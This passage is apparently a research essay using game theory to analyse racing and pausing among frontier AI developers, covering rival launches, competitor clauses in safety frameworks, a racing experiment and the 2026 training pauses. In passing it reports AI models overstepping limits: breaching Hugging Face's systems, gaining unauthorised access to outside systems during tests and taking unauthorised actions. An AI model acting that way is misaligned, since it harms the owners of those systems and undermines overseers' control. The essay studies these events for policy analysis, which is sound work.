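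Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how such a belief may work inside a company. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and left about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. He thinks the company's founders were sincere and its staff are unusually altruistic, and he sees this as the source of the problem, because people who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh says the bar for any decision that risked falling behind was very high. By his account, Anthropic began by doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it was desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

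He adds that this gives the company an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would make its own speed harder to justify. If he is right, the risk estimates result partly from the decision to race, so we cannot use them to explain that decision.

Doubt about a rival's carefulness can also change the game when restraint means slowing down. Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 15% if it races and 3% if it slows. If it expects a slowed rival to be just as careful, R is −0.27 and T is −0.5, so it would keep to a mutual slowdown. If it thinks the rival would carry a 10% risk even at the slower pace, with its other estimates unchanged, R drops to −0.55, which is below T, and it would rather race to make sure of winning.

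Anthropic starts from the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the founders expected AI to matter enormously and found the models hard to predict and control, so they felt they "really needed to get it right". The company adds in its scaling policy that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Amodei has rejected the charge that he thinks only he can build AI safely, calling it an "outrageous lie" in an interview that Fortune reported on. In his January essay, he also lists AI companies among the main sources of danger and makes no exception for his own. He can hold these views and still think Anthropic is somewhat safer than the rest, which is all the calculation requires.

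The belief may also be true. Zarkesh's evidence for motivated reasoning is mostly his own change of mind after leaving, and both leaving a company and staying there can bias a person's judgment of its case. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next pre-training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. A company that always put its lead first would have done none of these. Evaluators with access to several companies could check part of the disagreement by comparing how well each one controls its models, which would give a developer that was wrong about its rivals less excuse for not changing its mind.

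## How developers respond to rival launches

When a rival launches a better model, a company has to decide whether to release its own sooner, spend more, test less or carry on as before. These decisions cost money, whereas a company leader can name a probability of catastrophe in an interview without changing any plans. The decisions are therefore better evidence than interviews of whether the company prefers racing (P) or holding back (S) when its rivals race.

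### What a reply can show

Chicken is the only one of the four payoff orders in which we would expect a developer to hold back after a rival's launch, so seeing a developer race in reply doesn't help us distinguish the other three. Racing doesn't quite rule out chicken either, because the developer may be waiting for its rival to back down.

In a strict one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a developer is already going as fast as it can before a rival's launch, so the launch should not change its speed. If it speeds up afterwards, it must have been able to go faster before, and its best speed probably depends on its rival's.

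That still doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Suppose a developer's ideal speed is a fixed amount plus half its rival's speed, and the developer loses more the further it is from that ideal, whether faster or slower.

| Fixed amount | Ideal speed if the rival goes at 1 | Ideal speed if the rival goes at 2 | Choice if only 1 and 2 are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2, whatever the rival does |
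| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | The same as the rival |

Both developers speed up by 0.5 when the rival's speed rises from 1 to 2. If they had only two speeds to choose from, the developer in the top row would be in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and the developer in the bottom row would be in a stag hunt.

In some models, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how much of a developer's speed is a response to rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a case with three labs in which AI-driven research would take 36 months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and 4% if they coordinate fully. Removing only the contest between the labs, while leaving their other reasons for haste, lowers the risk by 65 of those 71 percentage points. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures don't measure the real contest, but launches are one of the few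 occasions when outsiders can observe it.

### Google and OpenAI under pressure

Product timing is the easiest change to see. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days later and opened it to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and it released o3-mini 11 days after R1. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Altman declared a "code red" about two weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

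Developers also changed their spending and staffing after rival launches, though not always because of them. Google reassigned teams to AI products after ChatGPT launched. During its code red, OpenAI put more people on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. This sped up one product by slowing others, so it did not necessarily make the company faster overall. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 appeared, but a plan of that size must have been in progress before the launch.

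There is less evidence about safety testing. *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Google was considering speeding up its approval process for AI products and reassessing how much risk to accept in releasing them. If Google made these changes, it gave up some restraint because of a rival's launch, which fits the simple model's definition of racing better than an earlier launch date does.

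None of these cases shows that anyone trained models faster. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, and OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months. A rival's launch can change when a company finishes and releases a model, but any effect on the next big training run would appear much later and be hard to separate from the effects of whatever else had happened by then.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer slowing down because a rival had launched something. OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, but because of concerns about its own models, not to give way to a rival. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the incident in which one of the company's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good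 at hacking. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for similar development elsewhere.

### Plans, coincidence and chips

Some launches that look like replies to a rival were already planned. Three days before DeepSeek released R1, Altman said o3-mini would be out in about two weeks, and it was. DeepSeek may have affected how OpenAI priced or presented the model, but it doesn't seem to have changed the date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other on the morning of 5 February 2026. The companies may have been competing for attention, but neither can have built its model in response to the other's launch.

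Close launches also happen by chance. If a company releases a notable model every 60 days on average, at random times, it has a 21% chance of releasing one in the two weeks after any given date. With three such companies, the chance that at least one does is 50%, so a journalist who looks for a response to every launch will find an apparent one about half the time, even if no company is responding to another.

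Developers may also speed up together because they all benefit from the same technical advance. If several receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter, their next models are likely to arrive together. Google trains largely on chips of its own design, so one test is whether its launches are timed differently from those of companies that rely on Nvidia. New methods can have the same effect, and they spread more easily than chips. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks, attributes OpenAI's more frequent releases to advances in reasoning, which can add capabilities with less training than before.

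Even a launch that is a real response to a rival's may be ordinary product competition. Phone makers rush to match each other's new models without fearing a catastrophe, and a developer that saw no danger in AI would do the same. Its speed would show that it cared about losing customers, but not whether it would prefer everyone to slow down.

### An experiment with fixed rules

A developer learns from a rival's launch that the rival is racing, and the launch may also put the developer behind. The July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* helps to separate these two effects, because its participants could see both their opponent's last choice and their position in the race.

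In the experiment, people recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology, and the analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

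Each round is a deadlock (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6), but the whole race need not be. If each player sticks to one choice throughout, two safe players each expect 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. Two unsafe players each expect 18 + 50 = 68, minus the expected loss from a setback. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
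|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Between maximum risks of about 13% and 51%, the race as a whole is a prisoner's dilemma, but none of the treatments fell in that range. (Players could switch between rounds, which makes the real game more complicated. Among four simple strategies, for instance, starting Safe and then copying the opponent is the only equilibrium at 90%, while at 60% it pays to start Unsafe.)

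The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The more interesting results came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions made after the first round.

The opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

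Being behind mattered too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). That result is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates imply that the effect reverses, with each step ahead raising the odds of Unsafe by nearly a fifth. Some players seem to have taken risks to catch up and others to stay in front.

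These results show why it is hard to infer payoffs from behaviour. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed the payoffs a great deal but had little effect on behaviour. Behaviour did change with the opponent's last move and the state of the race, even though the rules stayed the same. Similarly, a company that speeds up after falling behind may have the same preferences it had when it was ahead and looked more careful.

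The experiment is limited evidence about AI developers. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster caused by one AI company could hurt everybody. The participants played for small sums, and 44% of them came from South Africa and 11% from Poland, while most frontier developers are based elsewhere. The regressions also pool the three treatments, so they don't show whether players copied each other less in the deadlock than in the stag hunts. Still, the players were responding to each other, which a strict one-shot analysis would have missed.

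### How long companies test

If competition wears down restraint, the effect may show in how long companies spend on safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, write that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. They add that other companies had published their safety reports months late or not at all.

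A developer may spend less time on testing because its tests have become faster or because it is testing less carefully. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and reserves slower "deep dives" by experts for when the company wants more evidence. A test that used to take a month may now take an afternoon. But a company under pressure would also have a reason to say its tests had become faster, and the number of days alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

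Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of release dates or testing periods, although the data would be fairly easy to collect. A study could record when each model was finished, when outside testers got access and when the public did, then compare models that were in testing when a rival launched with models that were not. If testing regularly ended early in the first group because companies skipped tests rather than running them faster, that would be good evidence that restraint depends on what rivals do. Launch dates announced before the rival moved would be especially useful, because they show when the company would otherwise have launched.

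The work so far is theoretical. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that safety frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when. In their model, a lab decides how long to give defenders, such as people who fix software, access to a new model before attackers can use it. A longer head start protects people better but costs the lab more in delayed business. A rival's launch could shorten the best head start because it makes delay more expensive and, if the rival's model is just as useful to attackers, means the delay protects fewer people. So a lab that cared only about public safety might release sooner once a rival had launched, and an observer could mistake this for greed.

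### Rules that loosen when rivals do not follow them

Several companies have written that second reason into their safety rules. These rules are unusually good evidence of what a company would do if others raced, because the company writes them before it is in a race itself and looking for excuses.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers the possibility that another developer will "develop or release" a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if

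- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had released a similar one. Under OpenAI's framework, however, it would still have to be safer than the rival. A rival's unreleased model could also be enough for the framework's clause to apply, although the company's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases a system.

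Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers should also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this judgment. A rival's launch could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without using the clause or telling anyone.

The clause implies that OpenAI prefers P (both developers loosen) to S (only the rival loosens), at least where safeguards are concerned. OpenAI's stated reason is that its own safeguards achieve less when another developer has none, and it doesn't mention customers. That fits a stag hunt well, because the company keeps its safeguards as long as others do and may loosen them when others don't. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could publish the same clause and mean only the part about loosening. A company in chicken would privately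 plan to tighten its safeguards when a rival dropped them, but it might still publish the clause to make the rival back down.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. The clause alone doesn't establish that. A company that meant to cut corners whenever convenient would be better off with a vague rule than with one that requires it to announce what it has done.

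Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six include Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause at the time.

Google DeepMind has changed its wording several times. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it had removed that line by September. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company still considers what rival models can do and how well protected they are when it decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe enough to release. For models that could automate AI research,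 it leaves rivals out of the corresponding test but lets security match that of similar models. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to stay ahead of rivals or to announce a change.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Once a rival has released a model that could do the same harm, Meta's might no longer count as critical, even if Meta never decides to relax its rules.

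xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a framework but was not among the six. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an AI evaluation group, describes xAI's policy as relying heavily on benchmark scores, and a fixed score doesn't move when a competitor launches something. Both Meta and xAI have published new or updated frameworks since, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), so the 2025 rules may no longer describe what they would do.

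The argument behind these clauses is strongest for a single well-informed criminal who will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that it is weaker for most other dangers. Bad medical advice does more harm if more people receive it. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models roughly double the chance. A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, when it can barely measure these things for its own model. And companies have a motive to think badly of their competitors' safeguards, as Zarkesh said of Anthropic's view of OpenAI.

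OpenAI's version could lower standards only to a point. Suppose the least careful developer has safeguards worth 20 on some scale and everyone else has safeguards worth 80. If all the others had OpenAI's clause, they could not fall below 20 unless the least careful developer got worse, but that one company could still lead each of them to drop from 80 to just above 20.

The clause has recently become less hypothetical for OpenAI. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Safeguards at that level are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and says that securing its research systems has caused long delays. A rival that skipped these safeguards would save considerable money and time, and OpenAI would then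 have to decide whether to follow.

The clause still seems to have been in force at that point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, has no such clause, but it leaves the older framework in place, and *Path to Astra* still links to the April 2025 version. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the older framework but did not mention the clause. If the new version drops the clause while competitors keep theirs, OpenAI will have promised to keep its safeguards even when others race. The launches since ChatGPT provide no evidence that any developer is willing to do that.

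## What rivals do when one developer pauses

Launches show how developers behave when a rival races, and pauses show how they behave when a rival holds back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work more than once. If the game is a stag hunt, the other developers should also pause once they trust that the pause is real, but in a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or deadlock they should race.

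We learn more from a rival that follows a pause than from one that doesn't. If a developer slows down only because another has, it is very probably in a stag hunt, or in a repeated dilemma that works like one. In harmony, it would have slowed down already. If it keeps going, it may be in one of the other three games, but it may also be in a stag hunt and have missed the news of the pause, disbelieved it, or expected it to end within days.

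### The pauses of 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that only a closed network of partners got access, amid concerns about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Willison (2026) says the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were released on 9 June, so the public waited about two months. Anthropic presumably lost some sales by waiting, but a company can withhold a finished model and still train the next one. The announcement also showed rivals how far Anthropic had got, which would give even a developer in a stag hunt a reason to race.

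OpenAI's first pause followed a security incident in July. On 7 August, the company said it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. This pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it had paused because monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of what its models could do. It restarted the large run on 28 August, as it wrote a few days later, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

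OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at between $4 million and $15 million. That leaves out the lost training time, which probably matters more to a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. But much of OpenAI's research did not slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

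Anthropic paused some training that summer too, but did not describe the pause until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, the company suspended cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model trains. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. In April, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to these environments for about a month while staff repaired them, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Rivals could see in April that Anthropic was withholding a model, but they probably did not know about the freeze.

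OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time for 11 days, after another security incident. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) describes a broader halt than August's, covering training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models. OpenAI kept one restriction after the halt, saying in October that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

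Anthropic's pretraining delay is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of that gap, while OpenAI's 11 days were about an eighth.

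### How much notice rivals had

A developer cannot follow a pause it doesn't know about, so the next table shows how much of each pause was left once it became public.

| What stopped | Public on | Ended | Notice for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9 June, with the next models | Two months, but only of a withheld release |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | 18 August | By 18 August | None |
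| OpenAI's largest planned run | 18 August | 28 August | 10 days |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | 31 August | Mostly by 31 August | None for most of it |
| Work on OpenAI's most capable models | By 27 September | Around 30 September | A few days |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | 30 November | January at the earliest | At least a month |

Even a company willing to match a rival's pause needs time to respond. Suppose it needs a week to confirm that the rival has stopped and decide what to do, and ten days of joint restraint to make up for interrupting and restarting its own training. It would then pause only if it expected the rival's pause to last at least another 17 days. Of the pauses in training, only Anthropic's pretraining delay clearly meets that condition.

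The table may also give the shorter pauses too much weight. A company in a stag hunt will slow down only if it believes its rival will keep holding back in the months ahead. OpenAI stopped because its safeguards were not good enough and resumed when it had improved them. A rival that understood this would expect OpenAI to be racing again soon, so the pause might not make it much more confident of mutual restraint.

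### What the others did

No company visibly stopped because another had. Anthropic continued to release models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* says that Mythos 5.1 came out only weeks after the UK AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by its predecessor. Anthropic also published test results for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, close to OpenAI's second halt, judging by a date in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But training and testing a new model takes more than a few days, so Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the halt began.

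Some events look like responses to a rival's actions. By September OpenAI was planning to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, much as Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to partners. Anthropic made its disclosure on 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI made its own. One could even see the two companies as taking turns, since OpenAI paused in August and September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

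The August dates don't support that interpretation. If Anthropic's pause began after it reported its incidents on 30 July, lasted at least three weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, it must have begun by about 10 August. OpenAI did not disclose its own training pause until 18 August. Anthropic may have known that OpenAI was slowing Astra, but the two companies also had a common reason to act. OpenAI's account of its July incident had prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models, and it found three. Meta also disclosed an incident in early August, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Companies that discover the same weakness at the same time may all slow down to fix it, regardless of whether the others do.

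We know less about what Google, Meta and xAI did. Anthropic stopped part of its training for weeks before it told the public, so a company that announced nothing may still have paused. Meta also had its own incident to deal with, so a slowdown there in August would not have shown that it was following OpenAI.

### When Anthropic said it did not need to pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the August events in the language of chicken. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused. The order of these announcements may not mean that Anthropic had refused to swerve and OpenAI had given way.

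But OpenAI's two-week pause was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, ten days before Anthropic's statement. The statement can't have been a reply to OpenAI's training pause either, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. Anthropic could have been responding to the 7 August news about Astra, but it publishes such reports every three to six months anyway, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and a 186-page risk assessment takes more than a week to write.

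Anthropic was probably also pausing part of its own training when it made the statement, since on the dates above a pause of at least three weeks would have included 14 August. A company can consistently suspend some risky training environments while maintaining that it need not stop work on its best models. But anyone who classified Anthropic as racing based on the statement would have been partly wrong about its behaviour.

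### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic sped up while OpenAI was holding back, it seems to have taken advantage of its rival's restraint.

The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

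METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

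The baseline is therefore Anthropic's average speed over 19 months, not its speed a year before. More importantly, the recent rate covers about a year, while OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Suppose Anthropic had otherwise improved at a steady 1.9 times the old rate. Its average over the year would have been about 1.77 times the old rate if it had stopped completely for those 25 days, and about 2.03 times if it had doubled its speed instead. Both figures are well inside METR's confidence interval, so we can't tell from the estimate whether Anthropic matched both pauses or exploited them.

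Training also takes time to affect benchmark scores. A model that Anthropic tested in October may have gained most of its abilities from training before August, so any change of plan in response to OpenAI might not affect scores until a later model.

The acceleration has other explanations too. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI helping with research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Progress had also sped up before, without any of these pauses. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, found that the best score on it began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, as reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

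Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. This shows that Anthropic does not want its rivals to go faster, but a developer would not want that in any of the three games. The secrecy also affects whether rivals can trust a pause. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed. If rivals cannot tell from outside that Anthropic has doubled its speed, they would also have trouble telling that it had slowed down.

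METR saw figures on training compute and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which might still help answer the question. If these were detailed enough, an evaluator could check whether Anthropic departed from its own plans after OpenAI disclosed a pause, and in which direction. That would be a much better test than comparing one year with another.

### What the pausing company reveals

If a developer stops while expecting its rivals to continue, it seems to prefer S (restraining alone) to P (mutual racing). That would rule out the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, leaving chicken or harmony. But a company can have other reasons to stop, several of which apply here.

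A developer may pause simply because it needs to fix something. Suppose a company is worth 100 and learns of a hole in its security. If it keeps training, there is a 5% chance of another breach, which would cost it 40 in lawsuits, lost customers and a spoiled share offering. The expected loss is 2. If a two-week pause costs only 1, the company should pause whatever its rivals do, and resume as soon as it has closed the hole. This could happen even in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation well. Its framework already required it to hold back a model with critical capabilities until it had suitable safeguards, so the August pause partly reflects that earlier rule.

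Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to explain this way because no incident prompted it. But one of its two stated purposes was to protect the model's weights, and Anthropic could quickly lose its lead if a competitor stole them. Six weeks of security work might therefore help it win the race. The alignment work is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up speed for safety, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

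Pauses can also help a company with its staff and investors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Because these benefits offset some of what a company loses by stopping, a pause is weaker evidence of its preferences.

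Finally, a company may pause in the hope that others will follow. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), spread evenly over a year, a company would commit to a full year of restraint only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to join. The threshold is lower if the company can pause for six weeks and return to racing if the rival hasn't joined by then. It gets nothing during those six weeks, then 4 a year if the rival joins and 2 a year if not, which is better than racing all year if the rival's chance of joining is above about 13%. A short pause can therefore be sensible even for a company that strongly dislikes restraining alone.

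A company in a prisoner's dilemma could run the same six-week experiment, but with the aim of secretly racing ahead once its rival stopped. If the rival didn't notice, that game's payoffs (T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0) would again make the pause worthwhile when the chance of the rival joining was above 13%. We could tell the two companies apart only by seeing what each did after its rival had joined the pause.

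Amodei has said he hopes others will follow Anthropic through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to adopt them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If this works, a rival that would otherwise prefer to race could copy a pause to keep its researchers. Competition for researchers would have changed its payoffs, so its restraint would not show that it had been in a stag hunt all along.

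Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works better for a company that is in front, but that staying in front also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on safety and a race on capabilities at once, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. A single pause would be weak evidence against that mixed record.

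Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Taken literally, this means that S would rise above P once the danger was great enough. That seems to conflict with the argument in Anthropic's scaling policy against pausing alone. Both could be true at different levels of risk, but a six-week delay by a company that still believes it can build AI safely doesn't test the promise.

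### Designing an informative pause

We should learn more from a rival's response when the possible kinds of rival would behave more differently. Suppose we think a rival is equally likely to be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how our estimate should change after four kinds of pause. The chances of slowing down are invented, but the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

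| Kind of pause | Chance of slowing: stag hunt / dilemma | Chance it is a stag hunt if the rival slows | Chance it is a stag hunt if the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed only afterwards | 10% / 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Public but short and partial | 20% / 10% | 67% | 47% |
| After incidents at both companies | 70% / 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Long, verified and unconnected with any incident | 80% / 10% | 89% | 18% |

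Most of the pauses in 2026 resembled those in the first three rows. Even if we knew exactly how every rival had responded to them, our initial view of which game developers are playing could not have changed much. The last row describes the pause we would want to see.

The company would announce the pause in advance, so that rivals could plan and researchers could find out what the rivals had already intended to do. Outside evaluators would confirm that training had stopped. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see data on its training compute, and confirming that a particular run had not started would reveal far less than the material Anthropic redacted. The pause would have to set the company back, because otherwise a company could use it to lure rivals into stopping at little risk to itself. It would cover most frontier training and last for months, since rivals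 need time to respond and would have little reason to follow a pause that was about to end.

The cause of a pause matters as much as its length. Like the court order or power shortage suggested earlier, it should hold back one company without teaching its rivals anything new about the risks. Willison records that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them. This is close to such a case, but the suspension only kept customers from using finished models. Anthropic could still train new ones, so rivals had no reason to expect its next model to be delayed.

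Even a well-designed pause by one company might not bring in rivals that are willing to pause but are waiting for each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A pause by two leading companies would also be a better test of whether the third is willing to pause, because it could no longer be waiting for either of them.

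Anthropic's current delay is the closest the industry has come to such a test. It is public, expensive and unconnected with any reported incident, and rivals learned of it when at least a month of it remained. Its main weaknesses are that outsiders have not confirmed it and that Anthropic can end it at any time. It also covers only the first stage of training for one model, so the company can use its chips for reinforcement learning or for serving customers in the meantime.

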